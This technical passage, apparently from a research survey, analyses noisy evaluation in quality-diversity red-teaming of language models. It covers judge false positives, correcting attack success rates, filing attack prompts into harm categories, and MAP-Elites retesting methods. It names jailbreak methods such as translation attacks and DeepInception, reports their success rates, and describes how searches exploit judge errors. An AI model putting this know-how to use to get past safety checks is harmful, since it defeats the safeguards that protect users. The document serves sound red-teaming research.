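Retesting with fresh responses would expose many of these mistakes, since a prompt that won its cell through an accidental false positive would be flagged only about 3% of the time. It would not expose a prompt that regularly draws the kind of response the judge wrongly flags. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that judge models recognised refusals well but tended to overrate vague agreement, such as a promise of step-by-step instructions that never follow. At least one judge also gave high harm scores to irrelevant responses and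 to responses that merely repeated the prompt. A search that keeps the highest-scoring prompts will favour those that draw such responses.

Samvelyan and colleagues gave this risk of gaming the judge as a reason for comparing responses instead of scoring them. Automatic and human evaluations differed in one of their experiments, which used Rainbow Teaming with a yes-or-no judge to find prompts that elicit insecure code or help with cyberattacks. The automatic evaluation counted every prompt in the finished archives as successful for all four targets. Human experts put the rate at 92% and 94% for the two smaller targets and 80% for the two larger ones.

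In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that gained most from false positives sampled up to 10,000 responses per request. It had the highest reported success rate against Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. Its rate became the lowest when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people had confirmed. This correction is rough because a request with several flagged responses has several chances to include a real success. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. They found panels of judges a poor substitute because the judges were nearly unanimous but wrong on some requests.

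### The same requests under three judges

In the repeated-sampling test by Nguyen and colleagues, the share of the 50 requests counted as successful depended heavily on the judge.

| Judge | One response per request | 100 responses per request |
|---|---|---|
| Check for refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3 30B with a written rubric | 0% | 50% |
| Informal check by hand | not reported | about 42% |

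Some responses that passed the phrase check were incoherent text containing words from the request. If about 4% or 5% of responses lacked a refusal phrase, whatever else they contained, that could explain both the 0% and the 100%. With one response per request, the phrase check looked as strict as the rubric.

Going by the manual estimate, most of the successes under the rubric seem to have been real, but the estimate is rough because one author made it without fixed criteria. The paper also doesn't make clear whether Qwen3 scored all 100 responses or only one picked by another scoring model. If it scored only one, it could have missed successes among the other 99.

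Nguyen and colleagues also compared eight attack methods on the same requests, using three targets. Attacks that translate the request into a less common language succeeded in 96% of cases according to the phrase check, 63% according to the classifier and 3% according to the rubric. These attacks ranked first of the eight under the phrase check and the classifier, and last under the rubric. The researchers read the 50 selected responses from one target, Vicuna 7B, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

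The classifier was stricter than the rubric on another attack, DeepInception, giving it a success rate of 0% compared with the rubric's 37%. The number of attempts also affected the results. On Vicuna, under the rubric, DeepInception succeeded 32% of the time and an attack based on rewriting succeeded 64% of the time. When the researchers gave DeepInception five responses instead of one and cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, the rates were 66% for DeepInception and 16% for the rewriting attack.

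No one has checked the Qwen3 judge against independent labels, and two of the attacks used the same model to write prompts or pick promising attempts. One of these had the highest average success rate under the rubric, 53%, but only 7% under the classifier. The experiment can't show whether the attack was especially effective or especially good at getting high scores from Qwen3. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that, where possible, the judge that guides a search should not also produce the final score.

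### Correcting the observed rate

If the judge's error rates are known, solving the equation for *q* gives the true success rate:

*p* = (*q* − *b*) ÷ (*a* − *b*).

Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for model judges, with *a* and *b* estimated from responses that people have labelled. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 3%, an observed rate of 60% corrects to 66%, 10% corrects to 8%, and 3% corrects to zero. If chance pushes the observed rate below 3%, the formula gives a negative number, and the sensible estimate is zero.

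The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it divides the sampling error by *a* − *b*. With the rates above, the error grows by 15%. For a weak judge with *a* − *b* = 0.2, it grows fivefold. Errors in the estimates of *a* and *b* add to it. If *a* equals *b*, the verdicts contain no information about *p* and the formula divides by zero.

When a judge flags nothing, it may have missed unsafe responses. The judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026), for example, caught only about a fifth of the problems in transactions handled by AI agents. If a judge catches every unsafe response, thirty unflagged responses rule out success rates above about 10%. If it catches one in five, they rule out only rates above about 50%, and if its sensitivity is unknown, they don't rule out any rate.

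When the judge's error rates are the same for every prompt in a cell, correcting for them changes the QD-Score and any published success rates, but not which prompt should win the cell, because the corrected rate always rises with the observed one. The order changes only when error rates differ between prompts, and then a single correction for all of them is wrong.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two targets that each produce unsafe responses half the time. The judge classifies 80% of each target's responses correctly, but it reports success rates of 46% for the first and 60% for the second. These figures imply a sensitivity of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16% for the first target, and 90% and 30% for the second. Similarly, one risk category in an archive could look more dangerous than another only because the judge makes different errors on each.

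*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case where the correction made such an error worse. Mistral Large judged two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared pair of error rates put it 33 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias, but the 95% interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. A different method, which starts from the human-labelled average and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine it, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points. The judge was close to useless on Gemma's answers, with *a* − *b* at only 0.09.

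Estimating the judge's error rates separately for each category takes many labels. Measuring a false-positive rate of 3% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 290 safe responses, so the ten risk categories in Rainbow Teaming would require about 2,900 human labels. Measuring sensitivity or accounting for differences between attack styles would require more.

Labels collected before a search cover responses to ordinary prompts. The search then selects for responses that the judge flags, including those it flags wrongly, so the false-positive rate among the elites can be much higher than in the labelled set. A developer could reduce this problem by sampling fresh responses to the final elites and having people label a random selection of them. Switching to a different judge helps only partly, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, three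 of the judges had accuracies between 51% and 59% overall, but between 17% and 30% on responses that all the other judges had got wrong.

### Comparing two responses instead of scoring each

Samvelyan and colleagues preferred comparisons partly because absolute scores saturate at the top of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found the same problem when it collected ten ratings of each response, with scores that clustered near the maximum and often tied. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) measured how much information comparisons can recover by having GPT-5 score responses from 0 to 100 and also compare them in pairs. The scores tied in 3,662 pairs where one response was better by the study's reference standard. Direct comparison picked a winner in nearly all of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time.

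A judge forced to choose between two responses may choose for bad reasons. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) gave the weaker responses irrelevant features that judges favor. This reversed about 35% of the comparisons but only 9% of the absolute scores. Yagubyan's judges regularly picked winners between answers they had given almost the same average score. On three datasets of political and social texts, *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) found absolute scoring at least as reliable as comparison when the judge saw five worked examples and the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. Such averages can fall between whole numbers, which reduces ties.

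These studies concern which of two texts is better, whereas updating an archive requires judging which of two prompts is better. Comparing fresh responses from both prompts would help, but it counts how often each prompt wins and ignores the size of each win. Suppose one prompt always produces a response of severity 0.5, while another produces severity 1 with probability 0.45 and severity 0.4 otherwise. The second has the higher mean severity, 0.67, but loses 55% of the comparisons. For yes-or-no outcomes, the difference between two prompts' chances of winning equals the difference between their success rates, so comparing fresh responses would rank the prompts correctly if the judge could declare ties. It would still not reveal either success rate, since the difference is the same for prompts that work 10% and 30% of the time as for prompts that work 70% and 90% of the time.

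## When repeated responses put an attack in different categories

In the examples so far, each attack prompt had a fixed category. But if a program assigns the category based on the target's response, sampling another response can put the same prompt in a different cell. Quality-diversity researchers use the term *descriptor noise* for random variation in the features that determine a solution's cell.

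### Why a misfiled attack can damage two cells

Suppose one prompt, the mixed prompt, always draws an unsafe response, which helps with fraud 60% of the time and exposes private information the other 40%. A second prompt, the privacy prompt, draws a response that exposes private information 80% of the time and a refusal the other 20%. The program samples five responses to each prompt, scores the prompt by the share that are unsafe, and files it under the most frequent category.

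The mixed prompt has a 32% chance of drawing more privacy responses than fraud responses. When that happens, it competes for the privacy cell, where its score of 1 will usually beat the specialist's, which averages 0.8. If it wins, the privacy cell holds a prompt that exposes private information half as often as the one it replaced. The fraud cell also loses a good candidate and stays empty if the search finds no other. Retesting the finished archive would move the mixed prompt to the fraud cell but would not restore the specialist, because the program has discarded it. An error in fitness alone would have affected only one cell, and the prompt that wrongly won it would still have been in the correct category.

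Flageat and Cully (2020) point out in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* that such mistakes can last. MAP-Elites keeps a solution that looks novel because of noise, and later solutions may never replace it.

In *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms* (2020), Engebraaten, Moen and colleagues studied a case where only the descriptors were noisy. They used MAP-Elites to design controllers for simulated drone swarms. The descriptors measured how well a swarm explored an area, maintained a radio network and located a transmitter. Fitness was calculated from the controller's settings alone, so it didn't vary between evaluations of the same controller. The researchers ran searches with 1, 5 and 10 evaluations per new controller, then re-evaluated every archived controller 100 times.

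| Evaluations per new controller | Cells filled by the search | Cells still filled after re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,937 | 700 (24%) |
| 5 | 1,957 | 724 (37%) |
| 10 | 1,841 | 743 (40%) |

Most of the apparent diversity came from similar behaviours that landed in different cells by chance. Averaging more evaluations made the recorded coverage less misleading, but using ten times as many evaluations per controller produced only 43 more genuinely filled cells.

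### The advantage of variable behaviour

Engebraaten and colleagues also evaluated a selection of controllers 1,000 times each. Many of these controllers were in cells at the edge of their usual range of behaviour. The researchers suggest that MAP-Elites may be biased towards solutions whose behaviour varies, because these sometimes land by luck in a cell that is hard to reach.

This could happen with attack prompts. Suppose a prompt and its near copies each have a 5% chance of landing in some rarely reached cell. After 50 copies, the chance that at least one has landed there is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, and an elite in such a cell faces few challengers. The copies of a steady prompt, by contrast, all compete for one cell. Since MAP-Elites picks each elite as a parent with equal probability, a family that holds five cells also produces five times as many offspring as a family that holds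 one.

The direct evidence for the bias is weaker, because Engebraaten and colleagues did not compare how long steady and variable controllers survived. *Benchmark tasks for Quality-Diversity applied to Uncertain domains* (Flageat, Grillotti and Cully, 2023) tested a simulated robot arm whose descriptor was the position of its hand. Every solution had the same fitness, but some had noisier descriptors than others. Neither plain MAP-Elites nor a version that averaged 30 evaluations favoured the steadier solutions. This shows that the algorithms don't select for stability, but not that they select for variability.

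### Three ways to assign a category

Rainbow Teaming sets an attack's category in advance, since the program chooses the destination cell before a model writes the prompt. Samvelyan and colleagues argue that this steers the search towards cells with weak attacks, avoids relying on a classifier that might put prompts in the wrong cells, and keeps the writing model from neglecting some categories.

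Other systems compute the category from the prompt. Mitra's program assembles each attack from a strategy and an encoding, which determine the attack's place in the grid. Mitra argues that such readable labels help developers group and prioritise weaknesses. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a similar grid for models that grade reasoning step by step. Its 25 cells are defined by the kind and size of the edit the program made to a worked solution. Shelar and Desell group prompts by their text, without fixed categories.

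Wang and colleagues use a judge to label the attack style from the prompt alone, and Llama Guard 3 to label the risk category from the prompt and one sampled response. Resampling the response can therefore change which of the 14 risk categories a prompt falls into, but not which of the 11 styles.

A prescribed category depends only on the instructions, and a prompt-based category depends only on the prompt *x*. A response-based category is a function *g*(*x*, *y*) of the prompt and a random response *y*, so it can change when *y* does.

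| Source of the category | Can a new response change it? | What the design loses |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed before writing | No | Accuracy, when a prompt strays from its instructions |
| Computed from the prompt | No | Information about which harm the target actually produces |
| Read from the response | Yes | A stable place for each prompt |

It is uncertain how often prompts stray from their instructions. Wang and colleagues ran Rainbow Teaming on their 154-cell grid and had their judges label the prompts, which covered 40% of the cells for Llama 3.1 8B, 46% for Qwen2.5 7B and 66% for Gemma 2 9B. If Rainbow Teaming supplied one prompt per cell, each prompt that matched its instructions would occupy a different cell, so at most 40% of the prompts for Llama could have matched. At least 60% would have had the wrong risk category or style according to the judges. Some of those mismatches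 may be the judges' mistakes or the result of an unusual response.

In Samvelyan and colleagues' own results, prompts seem to have produced the wrong kind of harm less often. For Llama 2-chat 7B, the attack success rate was slightly higher under Llama Guard, which counted only harm in the assigned risk category, than under GPT-4, which counted any kind of harm. If many prompts had produced the wrong kind of harm, Llama Guard's figure should have been lower than GPT-4's, unless Llama Guard was the more lenient judge.

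The two results may not conflict, because the judges had different tasks. Wang and colleagues looked for the best-fitting category, whereas Samvelyan and colleagues used Llama Guard to check whether a response violated one given category. The categories overlap, so one response can violate several. Overlap also lets nearly identical prompts fill many cells. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the filter that rejects prompts too similar to their parents, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but self-BLEU, a measure of shared wording, rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

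A prescribed label can also cause a good prompt to lose its cell. Rainbow Teaming's judge compares only how unsafe two responses are, so a prompt written for the fraud cell that elicits a severe privacy violation can displace one that elicits help with fraud.

Labels computed from the prompt have a different weakness. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* warns that two edits in the same cell may differ greatly in meaning, and that new kinds of edit may have no cell.

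### Why averaging doesn't work for named categories

With a numerical descriptor, the usual remedy is to evaluate a solution several times and choose its cell by the average descriptor. This can take many evaluations. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells with large noise, Flageat and colleagues found that most averages of fewer than 100 evaluations would fall in the wrong cell. In another test, where the descriptor occasionally jumped to a distant value, averaging 30 evaluations did worse than using one, because each average depended heavily on how many of the rare jumps it included.

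Named categories have no meaningful average. Suppose a program numbers fraud 1, self-harm 2 and privacy 3. A prompt that produces fraud half the time and privacy violations the other half would average 2, so the program would file it under self-harm, even though the prompt never produces self-harm content. Numbering the categories in a different order could change the result.

### Three replacements for the average

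The simplest replacement is to file the attack under its most frequent category. The mixed prompt belongs under fraud, and the chance of misfiling it falls slowly as the number of responses grows.

| Responses sampled | Chance of filing the mixed prompt under privacy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 25 | 15% |
| 101 | 2% |

A prompt that produces one category 90% of the time is much easier to classify, with only a 1% chance that a majority vote over five responses picks the wrong category. Majority voting therefore works well for prompts that nearly always produce the same harm, but it needs many responses for the rest. Even when the vote is correct, the archive no longer shows that the mixed prompt exposes private information 40% of the time.

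Storing a probability for each category keeps that information. The program would record the share of responses in each category. After 25 responses, the mixed prompt's share of 0.6 would have a standard error of about 0.10. These shares differ from the probabilities stored in Wang and colleagues' archive, which are the category probabilities Llama Guard gives for a single response. Llama Guard can be almost certain that one response concerns fraud even if the next one concerns privacy.

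Category probabilities don't show whether the responses in each category were unsafe, and multiplying them by the overall success rate can give the wrong answer. If a prompt's fraud responses are all harmless and its privacy responses are all unsafe, the product would credit it with fraud attacks that never work. The program can avoid this by scoring each prompt separately in every cell by the joint probability

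*s_c*(*x*) = P(the response is unsafe and belongs to category *c* | attack prompt *x*),

which it estimates as the number of sampled responses that meet both conditions, divided by the total number sampled. The mixed prompt then scores about 0.6 for fraud and 0.4 for privacy, and the specialist scores 0 and 0.8. With enough responses, each wins the cell where it is stronger. The same responses provide the scores for every cell, so this needs no extra calls to the target. There is also no single filing decision to get wrong, although chance can still distort the scores.

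*Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, a robotics paper, provides a close precedent. When a solution is being improved for a particular cell, it receives its fitness as its score if an evaluation lands in that cell. Otherwise, its score is the minimum fitness minus its distance from the cell's centre. Named categories have no distances between them, so we can drop the distance term. If a miss then scores 0 and an unsafe response in the right category scores 1, the expected score is exactly *s_c*(*x*).

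Wang and colleagues' training reward has nearly the same form. But in their archive, they file each prompt under the most likely category of its response and then compare prompts by unsafe score alone. If Llama Guard assigned a response a 51% probability of concerning fraud and a 49% probability of concerning privacy, they would still use the prompt's full unsafe score when comparing it with others for the fraud cell.

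Under joint scoring, one prompt can hold several cells. If every unsafe response belongs to exactly one category, a prompt's scores across the categories add up to its success rate *p*, so it can't add more than *p* to the QD-Score. If categories overlap, its contribution can exceed *p*. A prompt that competes in many cells also has more chances to score too high by chance. For example, a prompt with a true privacy score of 0.02 has about a 10% chance of producing at least one privacy-violating response in five, which would give it a score of 0.2 or more. A developer who wants a different prompt in every cell could let each prompt hold only the cell where it scores highest.

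Wang and colleagues do not report how often real attack prompts change category between responses, and the importance of these issues depends on that frequency. A prompt that asks for one specific harm will probably produce either that harm or a refusal most of the time. If so, how the method handles refusals may affect the archive more than switches between two kinds of harm.

### Whether refusals should count towards the category

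A refusal usually has a recognisable topic, so a classifier can assign it a category even though the target has done nothing harmful. Suppose ten responses to a prompt include seven refusals to help with fraud and three unsafe responses that expose private information. A majority vote over all ten would file the prompt under fraud with a success rate of 0.3, although the target never helped with fraud. Joint scoring gives the prompt 0 for fraud and 0.3 for privacy. Refusals don't count as successes in any category, but they must still count in the total number of responses, because leaving them out would raise the privacy score from 0.3 to 1.

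Counting refusals towards categories also changes the meaning of coverage, since a prompt that never works can still fill a cell. Against Gemma 2 9B, the unmodified prompts from public test sets covered 12% of Wang and colleagues' grid, or about 18 cells, with a QD-Score of only 2.2. The average score in an occupied cell was about 0.12, so Llama Guard rated the responses in most of those cells as more likely safe than unsafe. Coverage measured this way reflects the topics of the prompts more than the weaknesses of the target.

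Ignoring refusals when choosing a category requires many responses if the target is well defended. A prompt that works 5% of the time needs about 100 responses to produce five unsafe ones. If the prompt's unsafe responses split 60–40 between two categories in the long run, a majority vote over those five still picks the less common category 32% of the time.

A prompt that has drawn only refusals has no response-based category. Discarding it could lose a useful parent for later prompts. The program could instead keep it under its prescribed category with a score of 0 and leave it out of the coverage figure until an unsafe response shows which harm it produces, then move it to the category for that harm.

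## How quality-diversity algorithms spend repeated evaluations

Every retest of an old solution takes an evaluation that could have been used to test a new one. Quality-diversity researchers have proposed several ways to divide evaluations between the two, mostly for simulated robots, and have compared them since 2019. In several of these experiments, testing each candidate once and retesting those that entered the archive produced a better archive than guarding against lucky scores by testing every candidate many times before it could compete for a cell.

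### The noisy problem stated formally

In the 2023 formulation by Flageat and Cully, each evaluation of solution *i* draws a fitness, *f_i*, and a descriptor, *d_i*, from that solution's own distributions. The task is to find the archive *A* that maximises

Σ_{*i* ∈ *A*} E[*f_i*], with E[*d_i*] ∈ cell_*i* for every *i* in *A*,

where E means the expected value and cell_*i* is the cell that solution *i* occupies. For attack prompts with yes-or-no outcomes, E[*f_i*] is the success rate *p*. The sum is then the number of unsafe responses a developer should expect after sending every prompt in the archive once.

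An earlier formulation by Justesen and colleagues also maximised expected fitness, but it treated each measurement as a fixed true value plus random noise, which suits a faulty speed sensor. Flageat and Cully's version also covers a robot that walks on some trials and falls on others, and so has no single true speed.

An algorithm can only estimate these expected values from samples. It therefore needs a rule for how many times to evaluate a new attack before comparing it with a cell's current elite, and for whether to evaluate that elite again.

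### Testing every newcomer equally

*Fixed sampling* evaluates every newcomer *N* times, averages the results, and applies the usual MAP-Elites rule to the averages. It needs only a small change to the program, and all *N* evaluations can run at the same time. The method assumes the averages are accurate enough to treat as exact. The user has to choose *N* in advance, and even a hopeless newcomer gets all *N* evaluations.

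Fixed sampling never retests an elite, so a lucky average stays in the archive just as a lucky single score would. Averaging over more evaluations makes such luck smaller and rarer, but a long search gives it many chances to occur. Justesen and colleagues saw this on a test problem with noise in both fitness and descriptors. As the search went on, unstable solutions took over the archives built with fixed sampling, and both the number of cells really filled and the total true quality fell.

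Averaging can even do worse than a single evaluation. In one of their 2023 benchmark tasks, Flageat and colleagues added a rare, large drop to the measured fitness of a simulated robot arm. Plain MAP-Elites then outperformed a version that averaged 30 evaluations. To see how this can happen, suppose the drop is one point and occurs in 2% of evaluations. An average of 30 evaluations then has a 45% chance of including at least one drop. Each drop lowers the average by 0.033, which is enough to reverse the order of two solutions that differ by 0.02.

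This result depends on every solution having the same chance of a drop. If solutions differ mainly in how often they fail, the search has to compare their failure rates, and a single evaluation gives very little information about those rates.

### Retesting only where there is a contest

Justesen and colleagues proposed *adaptive sampling*, which spends extra evaluations on solutions that look promising. The procedure is simplest when only the fitness is noisy:

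1. The program evaluates a newcomer once and finds its cell. If the cell is empty, the newcomer takes it.
2. If the newcomer's average fitness is lower than the elite's, the program discards the newcomer and evaluates the elite one more time.
3. If the newcomer's average is higher, the program keeps evaluating it. The newcomer takes the cell only if it is still ahead after as many evaluations as the elite has had.

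Suppose an elite averages 0.70 over five evaluations. A newcomer scores 0.95, then 0.55, then 0.45, so its average falls from 0.95 to 0.75 to 0.65. That is below the elite's average, so the program discards the newcomer and evaluates the elite a sixth time. The next newcomer will have to stay ahead for six evaluations. An elite that survives many challenges is therefore well measured and hard to displace by luck. A newcomer whose first score is below the elite's average uses only two evaluations, one of its own and one of the elite.

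If descriptors are also noisy, a further evaluation can move an elite's average descriptor into a different cell, making it what Justesen and colleagues call a drifting elite. The program removes it from its old cell and has it compete for the new one. Each cell also stores some runners-up, and the best of them takes the drifting elite's place so that the old cell isn't left empty. The number of solutions in each cell is the archive's *depth*, and only the top one counts as the elite. In their tests, a depth of 10 worked better than a depth of 1, and a depth of 100 was no better than 10. The program rejects a newcomer for low fitness only if more than half of the newcomer's evaluations have landed in the cell it is competing for.

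The method corrects lucky scores better than unlucky ones. When only the fitness is noisy, a newcomer that is truly better than the elite but scores badly on its first trial gets no second trial. The method is also hard to run in parallel, because the number of evaluations one solution needs depends on the results of others.

Justesen and colleagues compared adaptive sampling with fixed averages of 1, 10 and 100 evaluations. Two of their three problems used the Rastrigin function, a standard test function with many misleading local optima. When only the fitness was noisy, adaptive sampling gave the highest total true quality. When the descriptors were noisy too, averaging 100 evaluations seemed best if the run stopped before the archive deteriorated, but detecting when to stop would itself take many evaluations.

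The third problem was to find varied ways for a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Averaging a fixed 10 evaluations did best, and adaptive sampling came second. The researchers ran the Rastrigin tests three times but the walking test only once, so the walking result is itself noisy. They concluded that the growth in evaluations per elite needed better control.

### Using relatives as samples

Deep-Grid, which Flageat and Cully introduced in 2020, handles noise without deliberately evaluating any solution twice. Each cell holds up to 50 solutions. Every new solution enters the cell it lands in, and if the cell is full, it replaces a random solution there, even one with a higher score. To choose a parent, the algorithm picks a random cell, then picks one of its solutions with probability proportional to score.

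Any resident can be replaced, however lucky its score was. In a full cell of 50, a resident has a 36% chance of surviving the next 50 arrivals and about a 2% chance of surviving the next 200. A good type of solution can last much longer through its descendants. If a solution truly belongs in its cell, its slightly altered offspring will tend to land there too, and if it is truly good, many of them will score highly and become parents themselves. The offspring of a solution that got in by luck tend to land elsewhere or score badly. Over many generations, the cell fills with near copies of a dependable solution, and evaluating each copy approximately retests the others.

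This works only if small changes to a solution cause small changes in its results. Flageat and Cully assume that fitness varies smoothly, at least locally, across the archive. The method needs no extra evaluations, but the random replacement that removes lucky solutions also removes excellent ones, so the search can have difficulty converging on the best. Each resident also has only one score, so the highest-scoring of the 50 may be the luckiest.

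Flageat and Cully tested Deep-Grid on the Rastrigin function, an eight-joint robot arm and a six-legged robot, with noise in both fitness and descriptors. Each run used an archive of about 10,000 cells and 20 million evaluations (5 million for the six-legged robot). They compared Deep-Grid with plain MAP-Elites, averaging a fixed 50 evaluations per solution, and adaptive sampling with and without drifting elites.

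Fewer than 20% of the elites in plain MAP-Elites were in the right cell, compared with about 80% in Deep-Grid. Deep-Grid also had the highest coverage and total quality after correction on every task, although its lead in quality was smaller. Adaptive sampling with drifting elites performed about as well as averaging a fixed 50 evaluations and reached that level sooner.

Adaptive sampling without drifting elites did worse than plain MAP-Elites. Retesting ensured that its elites had high fitness, but the program could not move an elite out of the wrong cell. Such an elite was harder to displace than one with a lucky score, because a weaker solution that belonged in the cell could no longer replace it by luck. Retesting fitness alone can therefore make an archive worse when the descriptor is noisy.

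Two details of the experiment complicate the comparison. The researchers tuned the mutation rate for Deep-Grid but used a conventional value for the other methods. They also measured each Deep-Grid cell by drawing from its residents 50 times, so the result describes a group of solutions, but most users want a single one. When they later also judged Deep-Grid by only the best resident of each cell, its scores fell slightly, but their conclusions stayed the same.

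### Retesting the whole archive

By 2023, researchers could simulate thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor, so repeated evaluations took much less time if researchers ran them in large batches. Flageat and Cully designed two algorithms for these conditions, both with a depth of 2.

*Archive-sampling* begins each generation, or round of the search, by emptying the archive. It evaluates every stored solution once more, updates its average fitness and descriptor, and puts it back wherever it now belongs. It then creates a batch of new solutions, evaluates each once, and adds them under the usual rule. A new solution can still take a cell by luck, but the algorithm evaluates it again in every later generation. The solution it displaced usually remains in second place and can return to the top when the new solution's average falls.

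This still compares a new solution's single score with an elite's average over perhaps hundreds of evaluations. *Parallel-Adaptive-sampling* makes the comparison fairer by giving each new solution as many evaluations as the median stored solution has had. That number grows during the run, so the search gradually tests fewer new solutions but scores each one more accurately.

Both methods assume the archive is small compared with the number of evaluations available. An archive with 1,024 cells and a depth of 2 needs up to 2,048 evaluations per generation before the program can try anything new, and most of them go to solutions it has already measured well.

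### Comparisons with equal budgets

Older comparisons often gave each algorithm the same number of newcomers per generation, which favours methods that evaluate each newcomer many times. Flageat and Cully instead fixed the total number of evaluations per generation, including retests. With 1,024 evaluations, plain MAP-Elites can test 1,024 newcomers, while fixed sampling, which here evaluates each newcomer eight times, can test 128.

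They compared seven algorithms on four tasks: the arm, the six-legged robot, a two-legged walker, and the ant, a four-legged robot that moves in three dimensions. They ran each algorithm ten times per task with budgets of 256, 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 evaluations per generation, as far as the budget allowed. In the arm and six-legged robot tasks, the noise affected all solutions equally. In the walker and ant tasks, it came from random starting positions and speeds, which some controllers handle better than others.

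The budget did not include the 512 further evaluations of each solution used to correct the finished archives. Correcting a full archive of 1,024 solutions takes 524,288 evaluations, about 1% of the number in a run of 3,000 generations with the largest budget. With the smallest budget, this would take about two-thirds as many evaluations as the search.

On the walker, plain MAP-Elites ended with a lower corrected QD-Score than generating controllers at random. Fixed sampling, which evaluated each new solution 32 times, also did surprisingly badly. With the smallest budget it was worse than plain MAP-Elites, and on the six-legged robot and the ant the two were about equal. Deep-Grid gave the best combination of corrected QD-Score and speed on the arm, the six-legged robot and the walker at almost every budget.

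On the ant, the hardest task, Deep-Grid led only when the budget was too small to retest a whole archive. With larger budgets, Archive-sampling and Parallel-Adaptive-sampling clearly beat every other method. Parallel-Adaptive-sampling scored slightly higher than Archive-sampling but took longer to run.

### Why accurate scores can produce a worse archive

Fixed sampling filled smaller archives on the six-legged robot and the ant, but it measured their contents well. Its QD-Score loss, the share of the recorded score that disappears on retesting, was similar to that of Archive-sampling, so wrong scores did not cause its failure.

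One reason is that it tried fewer candidates. With a budget of *B* evaluations for a single cell, fixed sampling can compare *m* = *B* ÷ *N* candidates. If true quality and noise both follow bell curves, the expected true quality of the candidate with the highest average is

*κ_m* × √*R_N*

standard deviations above the mean candidate. Here *κ_m* is the average maximum of *m* draws from a standard bell curve, and *R_N* is the reliability of an average of *N* evaluations. More evaluations per candidate raise *R_N* but lower *κ_m*. The table shows the result for a budget of 1,000 evaluations, with the noise in a single evaluation given relative to the true differences between candidates.

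| Evaluations per candidate | Candidates | Noise one-third as large | Noise equally large | Noise three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With 100 evaluations per candidate, the noise hardly matters, but only ten candidates get tried, and the best of ten is not very good. Ten evaluations per candidate is best at the two higher noise levels, and one evaluation is best when the noise is low. The calculation treats candidates as independent draws, but in a real search good solutions become the parents of better ones, so trying fewer candidates early on also slows later progress.

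The other reason is that fixed sampling can discard solutions that would make useful parents. Suppose a controller walks five metres on one trial in five and otherwise falls over at the start. Its average final position over 32 trials is about one metre from the start. A steadier controller may already hold that cell, so fixed sampling probably discards the new one. Plain MAP-Elites has a 20% chance of recording it at five metres, in a cell that may still be empty. That result overstates how far the controller usually walks, but some of its offspring may walk five metres more reliably.

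Archive-sampling gives a fragile solution a brief chance to reproduce. The solution enters the archive after one good trial, can become a parent immediately, and is removed if retests lower its average enough. Flageat and Cully concluded that admitting diverse solutions and retesting them later is better than admitting only reliable ones. This is consistent with the small archives that fixed sampling produced and with the similar failure on the ant in the 2024 study of performance and reproducibility. Neither study traced the ancestry of good solutions, so the idea that fragile parents are important is plausible but has not been tested directly.

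Fixed sampling may also work better than these results suggest. Before the 2023 comparison, Flageat and Cully tried averaging 32, 64, 128 and 256 evaluations and chose 32 as the best. Since that was the smallest number they tried, a smaller one might have done better. When they combined Deep-Grid with repeated evaluations, they tried 8, 32 and 64, and the smallest was again the best. Justesen and colleagues got their best walking result with 10 evaluations. Thirty-two is probably too many for these tasks, but the comparison doesn't show how well three or five would have done.

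Fixed sampling can also perform better on simple problems with plenty of evaluations. In 2024, Flageat and colleagues compared methods using 16,384 evaluations per generation. Fixed sampling tested 512 new solutions 32 times each, while Archive-sampling used 2,048 evaluations on retests and had 14,336 left for new solutions. In two artificial tasks where every solution had the same fitness and only consistency mattered, methods based on fixed sampling found the most consistent solutions, and those based on Archive-sampling found slightly less consistent ones. In another task, the methods based on fixed sampling reached the required balance between fitness and consistency, and the others did not. The researchers attributed this to errors in the estimates, since the methods based on Archive-sampling initially evaluated each new solution only twice, which gives very little information about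 how much it varies.

### Repairing an archive after the search

The Archive Reproducibility Improvement Algorithm (ARIA) starts from solutions that another algorithm has found. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* introduced it in 2023 as an add-on for any quality-diversity search. ARIA first evaluates each solution about 2,000 times to find the cell where the solution belongs on average, then tries to make it more dependable there.

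To improve a solution, ARIA creates thousands of slightly altered copies, evaluates each copy once, and ranks them by the single-cell scoring rule described earlier, which places every copy that lands in the target cell above every copy that misses it. It then shifts the solution's parameters towards those of the higher-ranked copies and repeats the process up to 100 times. A copy that lands in the cell by luck has little influence because it is only one of thousands.

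After ARIA has treated all the solutions it started with, it takes solutions from cells next to the empty ones and uses the same procedure to move them into the empty cells. The method therefore assumes that solutions consist of numbers that a program can adjust gradually, and that neighbouring cells have similar solutions.

The gains can be large. On the arm, ARIA's corrected QD-Score was 722, compared with 534 for fixed sampling with 32 evaluations. The sum of the solutions' probabilities of landing in their own cells, which can be at most 1,024, was 653 for ARIA and 259 for fixed sampling with an added reward for consistency.

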